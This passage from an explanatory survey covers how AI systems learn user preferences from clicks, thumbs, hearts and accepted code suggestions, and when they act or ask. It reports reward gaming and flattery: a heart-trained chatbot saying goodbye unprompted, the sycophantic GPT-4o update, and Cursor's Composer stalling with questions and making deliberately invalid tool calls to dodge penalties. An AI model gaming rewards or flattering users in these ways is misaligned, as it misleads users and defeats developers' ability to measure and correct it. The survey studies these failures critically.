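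The mistake does no harm for this poster, since an indifferent user is happy with a watercolour. It would matter if the club later needed a photograph and the system treated the old entry as an objection to one. With PASTA, later picks can more easily outweigh one careless click, but the user has no statement of the system's conclusions to correct.

A system can also combine the two kinds of answer. Biyik, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation*, describe a film recommender that asks the user to pick a film, then asks whether they would like something more or less thought-provoking. The first answer covers the whole film, and the second gives a direction on one attribute. Their model allows for errors in both answers and for uncertainty about what "thought-provoking" means, since the system has to learn that from the labels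 people attach to films. With the posters, the system could ask the user to choose one, then ask whether they would like warmer or cooler colours.

### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

Some systems search for the best output without trying to find out why a user chose one output over another. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation* does this using only comparisons. In *PABBO*'s (2025) formulation, the system receives only the winner of each comparison between two options, and has no other information about the function that determines how good they are.

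The method needs a space to search, such as a set of sliders for brightness, contrast and colour. It usually assumes that similar settings give similarly good results. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses this assumption to estimate the utility of every setting, and the uncertainty of each estimate, from the comparisons so far. A rule then picks the next pair to show, balancing settings with high estimated utility against settings with uncertain estimates.

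González and colleagues call the underlying function a "nuisance" because they don't need its values for their own sake. They look for the setting most likely to beat a randomly chosen alternative. If a higher utility always means a better chance of winning, that setting also has the highest utility.

The rule for picking pairs makes a large difference. *Efficient Exploration in Binary and Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2021) compared eight rules with random selection on standard test problems, in runs of 80 comparisons each. A popular rule, which picks the largest expected improvement on the best result so far, did only slightly better than random selection, probably because it often compared a setting with itself, which gives the system no information.

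Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, apply the approach to a user who has a particular image in mind and can't get closer to it by rewriting the prompt. Their generator builds an image from roughly 16,000 numbers, and searching all of them would take far too many clicks. Their method, MultiBO, instead searches a much smaller space of ways to shift, rotate, stretch and bend the generator's internal features. In each round, the user sees four images and picks the one closest to the target.

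Thirty volunteers judged which methods had come closest to the target images after 50 rounds. MultiBO had a win rate of 71%. The next best method, at 32%, replaced the person with a computer measure of visual similarity that had direct access to the target. A person's picks were evidently a better guide than that measure, even though the person only chose a winner each time.

Four images per round worked much better than two, with a similarity to the target of 0.94 against 0.81. Six were barely better than four, and ten were worse, which the researchers attribute to people picking less reliably when they have too many options. The search stalled in some harder cases, when all the images were about equally good or bad and the user had to pick one anyway.

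### Does the system need to know why?

These results suggest that much of the concern about ambiguous clicks may be unwarranted. If someone wants a poster and each round produces one they like better, the system doesn't need to determine whether they chose the last image for its medium or its colours.

The reply is often right for a single task. None of the four second questions would have improved the next hiking club poster. MultiBO shows that the approach can also work with real images, where nobody could list every attribute that matters.

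However, this approach can find a good output only if the space it searches contains one. Wen and colleagues object that preferential Bayesian optimisation usually adjusts a fixed set of numbers, while users of image generators want too many different things for a designer to list in advance. Rajagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that their restricted space limits the changes their method can make. The user must also be able to tell whether one image is better than another, and be willing to continue for long enough. Fifty rounds may be reasonable for a book cover, but not for a notice about a cancelled walk.

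The reply fails when the system has to use what it learned on a new task. Suppose the club now wants a newsletter without people, and the templates are a cool watercolour and a warm photograph. Knowing that the user liked a warm watercolour poster doesn't help the system choose, since each template has a 63% chance of having the attribute that mattered. If the system had swapped the colours in its second pair, the template matching the user's pick would have a 90% chance, provided that the user wants the same thing from the newsletter as from the poster. The swap would have helped with the newsletter even though it wouldn't have helped with the poster.

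Starting a new search for every task would avoid the problem, but a club secretary who needs something every week would have to keep answering the same kinds of questions. PASTA's user types can carry some knowledge from one prompt to another, but only about what similar users tend to like.

The system also can't rely on working out the reasons for a user's choices later from its records. As a search closes in on a good poster, the candidates become more alike. If they are all warm watercolours with no people in them, the user's picks can't show which of those three features mattered.

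## Thumbs, reactions and acceptances in deployed systems

Choosing informative pairs only helps if users are willing to keep comparing outputs. Most deployed products require much less effort from users, who see one output at a time and don't have to respond to it. A chat assistant puts a thumbs up and a thumbs down beneath its answer, a messaging app lets people add a heart to a reply, and a code editor lets the programmer accept a suggestion by pressing Tab.

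### A reaction to one output

Developers usually treat these signals as evidence of *satisfaction*, meaning how pleased the user is with an output after seeing it. Suppose the hiking club's secretary asks a chat assistant to describe a route. If we adapt the Bradley-Terry model to a single answer A, the log odds that the secretary is satisfied are u(A) − c, where c is the secretary's standard. In a comparison, the other answer's utility replaces c. The secretary might therefore give a thumbs down to the best description anyone could write, or a thumbs up to one they would have rejected if they had seen a better one.

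Satisfaction can also differ from the user's longer-term interest. The secretary may give the description a thumbs up on Tuesday and find on Sunday that it has led twenty walkers to a footbridge that no longer exists. The thumbs up was sincere, but the secretary gave it before learning about the footbridge.

### Who presses the button

Few users react to the outputs they receive. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers at Google who used a chat assistant in their code editor over nine weeks. The developers sent about 36,000 prompts and rated about 200 of the answers, or 0.6%. With roughly one rating for every two developers, ratings alone could hardly reveal any one developer's preferences.

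The researchers also had a language model judge the sentiment of each prompt that followed an answer, and it found 13 times as many reactions as the thumbs produced. About 7% of all prompts were negative, such as "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!", and 1% were positive. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, their labels matched 85% of the model's negative labels, 75% of its neutral ones and 69% of its positive ones. The model probably missed many reactions, since it labelled most prompts neutral and a quarter of the neutral labels in the sample didn't match. *WildReward* (2026) found a similar imbalance in 10,000 follow-up messages to a chatbot, with 17% negative and 1% positive.

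These figures don't necessarily mean that most users are unhappy. Users have to say that their code doesn't work to get it fixed, but they can move on without comment when it does. If dissatisfied users are also more likely to press a thumb, ratings will make a product look worse than it is. The table shows two imaginary assistants that each give 10,000 answers.

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
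|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Satisfied users who rate | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Dissatisfied users who rate | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Thumbs up | 24 | 24 |
| Thumbs down | 36 | 36 |

Both assistants appear to satisfy 40% of users, although the first satisfies 80%. In general,

odds of a thumbs up among ratings = odds of satisfaction × (response rate when satisfied / response rate when dissatisfied)

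For the first assistant, this is 4 × 1/6, or 2/3.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tried to correct this error in a simulation. They took about 10,000 language model answers, 62% of which GPT-4 had scored as good, and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one. Only 26% of the resulting ratings were positive. Weighting each topic by its share of all conversations raised the estimate to just 36%, because dissatisfied users were still more likely to respond within each topic.

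Their best method added assumptions about how often satisfied users respond and how much more often dissatisfied users do. It estimated that 55% of answers were good, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. They say that a company can get these assumptions from its feedback data. That seems doubtful, because both assistants in the table have three thumbs down for every two thumbs up, yet their users respond at very different rates. Wrong assumptions also add error. When satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often, the method was off by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the uncorrected average. A company could get better evidence by asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied and following up with those who don't reply.

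### What people think the thumbs are for

In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) reviewed the feedback tools in 32 products and tested a new design with 13 eBay users. The participants imagined a problem with an AI feature and showed how they would report it. They readily chose the thumbs for an unhelpful or irrelevant answer. For technical faults and problems they considered more serious, such as harmful content, some first looked for a report option or customer support, especially if they thought the thumbs only recorded a vote. A count of thumbs down may therefore leave out some of the worst failures.

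Participants also disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to the generated item or to the whole feature, even when the screen showed only one item. A thumbs down under a hiking poster could mean that the secretary dislikes the poster or dislikes having a poster generator on the site.

Most of the products didn't explain what would happen to the feedback, including whether it would change the user's own results or train the model for everyone. A user who expects personal results might give a thumbs down to a competent watercolour because they prefer photographs, while one who thinks the button is for reporting faults might leave it unrated.

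The study was too small to establish how common these misunderstandings are, and the participants were responding to imagined problems. But it gives reason to doubt that everyone who presses the same button understands it the same way.

### The case for using reactions

Reactions have an advantage over paid annotation because they come from people who know what they wanted. Users are also working on real tasks, so they can sometimes try an answer before reacting to it.

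A small team of labelers would also find it hard to match the volume of feedback from a deployed system. Whitfill and Slocum's five labelers produced about 25,000 judgments. A product that handles 100 million messages would collect 100,000 reactions even if users reacted to only one message in a thousand.

Selection effects do less harm when a company compares two versions of a product. Suppose the first imaginary assistant improves until it satisfies 85% of users, and the response rates stay the same. The positive share of ratings then rises from 40% to 49%. Both figures greatly understate satisfaction, but the company would correctly conclude that the new version is better. That conclusion could be wrong if the new version also changes who responds, and training a model to earn reactions may do that.

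### Training a chatbot on hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained language models for Meta's chat assistant on "love" reactions, hearts that users can add to an answer. They chose hearts because there were enough of them, their meaning seemed clear, and they were associated with users coming back. When the proportion of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This is only a correlation, and people who already liked the assistant may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return.

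Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers assembled a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, and trained a model to estimate the chance that an answer would receive one. They treated every answer without a heart as a negative example, so an answer that a user liked but did not heart counted the same as one the user hated. The model scored a random answer with a heart above a random answer without one 85% of the time. However, it distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual answers, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals.

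The researchers also tested whether a reward model could learn to rank answers without seeing two to the same prompt. They took a public set of comparisons, kept one random answer from each pair, and labelled it according to whether it had won. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on full comparisons. The lack of a visible alternative may therefore be a manageable problem. But the labels came from people who had compared both answers, so the test didn't include the effects of voluntary feedback.

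The heart model was good at predicting how a new version of the assistant would change the rate at which real users gave hearts. Across ten versions not trained to earn hearts, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with that change.

The researchers then used it to train three versions of a larger model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts. Users sent at least a million prompts to each version in a live test.

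| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts increased by 9.7% and 28%, although the first figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. The version with the 28% gain had a 16% lower helpfulness score, even though the paper's introduction describes the gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

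The extra hearts came mostly from role play, relationship support and casual chat. Answers became more cheerful, and the version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye when the user wasn't ending the conversation. In one conversation it did this turn after turn while the user typed gibberish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often give hearts at the end of a conversation.

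Users give a heart only if they are pleased and bother to react. If half of users are pleased and 0.2% of those react, the heart rate is 0.1%. The rate could rise to 0.128% because 64% of users are now pleased, or because 0.256% of pleased users now react. A goodbye gives people an occasion to react, so some of the gain may have come from a larger share of pleased users reacting. The live test measured only how often people gave hearts, so it can't separate the two causes.

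Han and colleagues limited the problem by keeping the weight on hearts low. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer scores well on helpfulness, which should still allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation.

### Satisfaction and longer-term interest

After an OpenAI update in April 2025, GPT-4o in ChatGPT flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. In this early assessment, OpenAI also named changes to memory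 and newer data as possible contributors, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

Users' reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a small trial that suggested users liked it. The company's trials use side-by-side comparisons as well as thumbs, so users evidently may not object to flattery even when they are shown an alternative.

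OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) adds that the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Returning is a later signal than a thumbs up, but it doesn't prove that the user benefited. People can keep returning to something that doesn't benefit them, as the owner of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's smart pantry did with Doritos.

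In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conflicts between users' ratings and their longer-term interests in more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a persecution theory or writing every message the user sends to a partner. For all three kinds of distortion, flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

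The results were different when there were signs that the distortion had actually happened. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still had above-average ratings, but ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or made judgments that didn't reflect them. Users who still hold a false belief have no reason to regret it yet, but the researchers point out that conversations in the other two groups often contain expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me".

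The researchers caution that users chose whether to give these ratings, so the conversations differ from ordinary ones and may over-represent problems. This selection could also affect the comparison of ratings. For example, if people who seek relationship advice press thumbs up when they are pleased but rarely press thumbs down, their conversations will have a high share of thumbs up without being unusually satisfying. The data also doesn't show how the same users would have rated a different answer.

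The effect may also weaken when developers combine thumbs with other evidence. Sharma and colleagues used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to choose among answers to prompts that invited this kind of distortion. Selecting answers this way did not change the rate of distorting answers much.

Users may also be satisfied because they can't see that something has gone wrong. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested small customer-service assistants that trained each night on the day's apparent successes. A separate model identified these from the reactions of simulated airline and shop customers, who couldn't see the database the assistant was changing. About 80% of the conversations it selected were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. After 30 days, the larger assistant's average test score had fallen from 23%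 to 4%. The score of same-sized assistants that trained only on real successes also fell, to 13%, so the false successes may not explain the whole decline.

In a separate shopping test, the simulated customers knew whether the assistant had bought the right item. After two weeks, four of the five assistants that learned from reactions still performed nearly as well as those that learned from true outcomes, but they declined later.

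### What an accepted code suggestion means

Code editors collect far more reactions than chat assistants, because programmers accept or pass over suggestions as part of their work. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company behind the editor Cursor trains on these choices. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

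0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The training method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so the company releases a new version and collects data from it within about two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers would accept about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of work, and would have fewer unwanted ones to ignore. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the accepted code was any better.

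A programmer may press Tab because the code is right, because it is close enough to edit, or to see how it looks in place. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on the acceptance rate of its Copilot assistant could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company now also measures how many characters programmers accept and keep, since they may delete accepted code later.

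Rejections are ambiguous too. The system in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who stops to answer the phone would count as rejecting the suggestion, and so would one who reads it and types the same code by hand.

Cursor trains Composer, a model that makes larger changes to code, on how users respond after it edits their code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. They prefer real users to simulated ones because simulating a user is much harder than simulating the user's computer.

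Composer also learned to game the reward. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, with no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. The developers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. They had also been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files, so it learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail. The developers then began counting those requests as failures.

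Jackson and colleagues argue that a model can less easily get away with gaming when real people are trying to get work done. This is plausible for code that won't run, because the programmer soon finds out. It is less convincing for a flattering chatbot whose users give it a thumbs up, or for code with a security flaw that goes unnoticed for years.

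## When to act on an inferred preference and when to ask

Once a system has estimated what a user wants, it has to decide whether to act on that estimate. It can go wrong in two ways. It may infer a preference from too little evidence, for example by recording that the hiking club's secretary likes watercolours when the secretary clicked on one because it had no people in it. Or it may infer the preference correctly but apply it where it doesn't belong. The secretary may love watercolours on posters and still need a photograph for a notice about a damaged footbridge.

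More clicks on posters can correct a mistaken belief about what a user wants in posters, but they are little evidence of what the user wants in safety notices. They can even make things worse by increasing the system's confidence in a preference it is about to misapply. *When More Data Is Not Enough* (Askour and Merimi, 2026) gives the example of a customer who has always bought large, dark furniture and now wants a small bedroom to feel more spacious. The purchase history is accurate, but recommending more large, dark furniture would not meet the request.

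The chance that a system is right to act on a preference is therefore a product:

P(right to act) = P(preference is real) × P(it applies here, given that it is real)

If the system assigns a 90% probability to the secretary liking watercolours, and a 60% probability to that preference extending to notices, the probability that the secretary would like watercolours on notices is 54%. More poster clicks could not raise this above 60%.

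### A rule for acting or asking

Suppose that a question would settle the matter. The system should then act without asking if

P(wrong guess) × cost of a wrong guess < cost of a question

Suppose a question takes 10p worth of the secretary's time. A wrong draft costs 30p, because the secretary has to look at it and ask for another, and a wrong print run costs £200. If there is a 20% chance that the secretary doesn't want a watercolour, the expected loss is 6p for the draft and £40 for the print run. The system should show the draft without asking, but ask before printing.

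The last column of the table gives how many more clicks one medium needs than the other before the system can act without asking. It assumes even starting odds and, as in the earlier example, a user who favours one medium by a utility gap of 1.

| Action | Cost of a wrong guess | Act if the chance of error is below | Lead in clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a draft | 30p | 33% | 1 |
| Print the posters | £200 | 0.05% | 8 |

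The figure of eight is right only if the secretary's taste is fixed, the clicks are independent, and a preference shown in drafts also applies to the final print. Even a 1% chance that one of these assumptions fails is twenty times the permitted error, so the system should nearly always ask before taking a costly action.

The secretary's answers can also be wrong. If the secretary misreads the question 5% of the time, asking can reduce a 20% chance of error only to 5%. If the system's chance of error is already below 5%, asking doesn't help, because an answer that contradicts its inference is more likely to be a mistake than a correction. For the print run, showing the secretary a proof is a better check than asking another question about watercolours.

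*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces the idea of weighing questions this way to earlier design principles by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who recommended using dialogue to resolve important uncertainties about a user's goals while taking into account the burden of that dialogue.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller version for assistants based on language models. A language model writes several hypotheses about what the user wants, and the system weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates how a user would answer a question under each hypothesis. It asks only if the expected result after an answer, minus a penalty for asking and answering, is better than the expected result of acting now.

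In simulated household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, the method satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly as many as an assistant that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 to 59%. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, it asked for clarification less often when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, since a correction also provides information. Language models played all the users, so the results don't establish how much real people mind being asked.

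### What people want and what models do

In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) studied how assistants should respond as evidence about a preference changes. They call a preference established if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, uncertain if the evidence is ambiguous, and revised if newer evidence replaces it. In their example, a user says they like savoury food (established), later mentions exploring local bakeries (uncertain), and eventually says they have come to enjoy something sweet (revised).

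Annotators working in five languages made about 1,500 choices between replies that used different strategies. The table shows how often they preferred each one.

| Strategy | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check that the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Hedge between options | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
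| Change course on new evidence | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

When the preference was uncertain, people wanted the assistant to ask, check or hedge, with no clear favourite among the three. They saw little need for any of these when the preference was established.

Eight language models then wrote their own replies to similar dialogues. When the preference was uncertain, 59% of replies mainly acted on it, and only 36.9% mainly asked, checked or hedged. A strategy picked at random from the five would have been suitable 60% of the time. When the models instead chose from four ready-made replies, two of which were suitable, they picked a suitable one 82.4% of the time. They also followed a strategy on 95% of turns when the researchers told them which to use. Their main difficulty was choosing a strategy while writing a reply.

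Prompting did not reliably help. Instructions, examples and step-by-step reasoning tended to make the models more cautious, even when the user's preference was clear. Training was more effective. Across four open models, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of replies with a suitable strategy from 48.0% to 55.5%. Adding a reward for matching the models' internal representation of a strategy to people's choices raised it to 65.5%.

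The 59% figure may include some sensible replies. Dey and colleagues scored each reply by its main strategy, and many replies that acted on a preference also contained a question or a hedge. A draft followed by "would you rather have a photograph?" may be the best response when drafts are quick to produce. The benchmark doesn't vary how much harm a wrong guess would do, so it can't distinguish offering such a draft from ordering a print run without checking.

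### Applying preferences where they don't belong

*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) found a similar gap when models had to decide which of a user's preferences suited a task. Gemma 4 31B correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences on one benchmark when it only had to sort them, but when it wrote replies, it used those same preferences heavily, scoring 9.44 out of 10 for leakage.

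Just telling a model that it would have to write an answer next made it more likely to label a preference as applicable, but barely changed its ability to distinguish suitable preferences from unsuitable ones. The researchers therefore had each model sort the preferences in a separate call, then gave it those decisions when it wrote the reply. Gemma's leakage score fell to 1.06, and Gemma used the suitable preferences as well as before. On two other sets of tasks, leakage fell less, from 8.30 to 5.23 and from 6.77 to 4.93.

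This suggests that before a system starts writing, it should decide whether to act or ask. It may also partly explain why step-by-step reasoning barely helped the models Dey and colleagues tested, since those models reasoned and replied as part of the same task.

Evidence from real users also supports restraint. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared two answers to a question they had once asked. Only one answer drew on their personal memories. With ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. With instructions to use memories whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers selected pairs in which memories made a substantial difference, so these figures don't describe everyday use.

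Automatic judges favoured answers with memories more than people did. In comparisons where people had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memories 45% of the time, while two automatic judges chose it 67% and 81% of the time. A developer who relied on such judges would probably personalise too much.

### Filling gaps with stereotypes

Models can also infer a preference with too little evidence from the user. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether OpenAI models could infer simulated users' preferences from hints in long conversations, such as details in an email that the user wanted to improve. The models were right on 48.9% of preferences that fitted stereotypes, 41.6% of neutral ones and 33.0% of those that went against stereotypes. The researchers suggest that the models relied on population priors.

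The models also struggled to distinguish other people's preferences from the user's. Their accuracy on this was 17.5%, with a wide margin of error, compared with 42.1% for users' own preferences. A club secretary who chooses posters on behalf of the members poses the same problem, because the choices may reflect the members' preferences rather than the secretary's.

### How far the findings apply to selections

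The studies by Dey, Jang and Jiang and their colleagues use conversations or written preferences, not binary selections. Of their findings, Jang and colleagues' probably applies best to binary selections. If a system turns a few clicks into the note "prefers watercolours", the model that generates the next output receives the same text as if the user had stated that preference. The model can misapply the note just as easily, and the note doesn't show how weak the evidence was.

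The 90.4% preference for direct action applies least to inferred preferences, because it was measured for preferences that users had stated. A preference inferred from a few clicks is closer to the uncertain case. But the 8.5% figure may be too pessimistic for an image generator, because the user can reject a poster at a glance.

Models could rely on stereotypes more when they infer preferences from selections than from conversation. A click usually contains less information than a sentence, so the prior has more influence on the model's conclusion. Models may also be worse at recognising uncertainty from clicks, because people in conversation often use words such as "lately" or "sometimes".

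Zhao, Hong and colleagues' *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) comes closer to testing inference from selections. In part of its benchmark, an assistant offers several options and a simulated user accepts or rejects some of them. The researchers designed some options to fit an intended preference and others to violate it, whereas real candidates usually differ in several ways at once.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than a million likes, dislikes, skips and other reactions on social media. Nearly 64% of these were skips, and the researchers never inferred a preference from a single skip, because the user may just have been busy. They gave one point to each explicit reaction that supported a preference and half a point to each implicit reaction. A lasting preference needed 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, while a short-term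 intent needed only 3. The researchers chose these thresholds for their own data, so another system shouldn't copy them. Even a strict threshold only prevents a system from inferring a preference too soon. It doesn't establish that the preference suits the current task, and a watercolour would be unsuitable for a safety notice even if the user had liked a hundred of them.

### Varied outputs and confirming questions

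When drafts take little time and computation to produce, a system can show both a watercolour and a photograph instead of choosing between guessing and asking, since the user's pick also serves as an answer. The drawback is that at least one draft is probably wasted, and the user has to compare them. Showing varied drafts also helps keep the user's options from gradually narrowing. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* that giving models a user's profile or past conversations made them leave out more suggestions that the user would have found useful.

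It is better for the system to ask for confirmation before taking an action it can't easily undo. But questions take up the user's attention, and *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that several tasks may compete for the same person's help. A question that costs the user 10p worth of attention on its own may cost much more when it is the fifth interruption of the morning.

Questions can also make users less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before each response. This group felt better understood and more satisfied, but spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a response, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also accepted 52% of responses that broke one of their stated requirements, while the others accepted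 39%.

Some of the additional acceptance was reasonable, because the questions had also made the responses fit people's preferences better. But people who had answered questions were more likely to accept an error if it was in a part of the response that a question had covered (60%) than if it was in another part (43%). For example, a user who has just discussed installing a lock may assume that the assistant got the installation date right.

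The rule for deciding whether to act or ask should include this cost. Suppose the poster has a 5% chance of containing another error, such as a wrong date, and asking about the medium makes the secretary 13 percentage points more likely to accept that error. The expected extra loss on a £200 print run is 0.05 × 0.13 × £200, or £1.30, which is thirteen times the cost of the secretary's time. Asking is still worthwhile if the medium has a 20% chance of being wrong, but the system should also show the date prominently.

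### Editable records and expiry dates

If users can see a record of what the system has inferred, they can correct mistakes without answering a question each time. The record works best if each entry shows where it came from and where it applies. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends separating what users said from what the system concluded, and temporary states from recurring preferences. The entry "chose watercolours for two posters" is easier to judge and harder to misapply than "prefers watercolours".

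Few people use the safeguard of an editable record. Participants rarely changed the requirements that Wen and colleagues' image tool had recorded. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform where AI representatives take part in discussions for their users. In 22 days, 13 users took only 48 actions to approve or revise their representatives' contributions, and some of those actions followed a reminder email. Correcting the record there also left earlier contributions unchanged. An editable record is therefore a poor reason not to ask the user before printing.

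Letting old inferences lapse requires no effort from the user. One person interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, said of a passing mood that "if it has to be remembered, one week is enough". *CAPTURE* (2026) describes a memory system in which different kinds of inference fade at different rates. A quarantined entry keeps about 15% of its weight after 14 days.

As an inference fades, the system should return to its prior rather than conclude the opposite. Suppose the system started at 50% and became 95% sure that the secretary wanted watercolours. If only 15% of that increase remains, the probability is about 57%. The chance of error is then 43%, above the 33% limit for a draft, so the system should ask again or show both media.

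A two-week expiry on inferred preferences also discards those that haven't changed. A club that makes one poster a year would have to repeat its choices each time, so the expiry suits a passing intent much better than a lasting taste.
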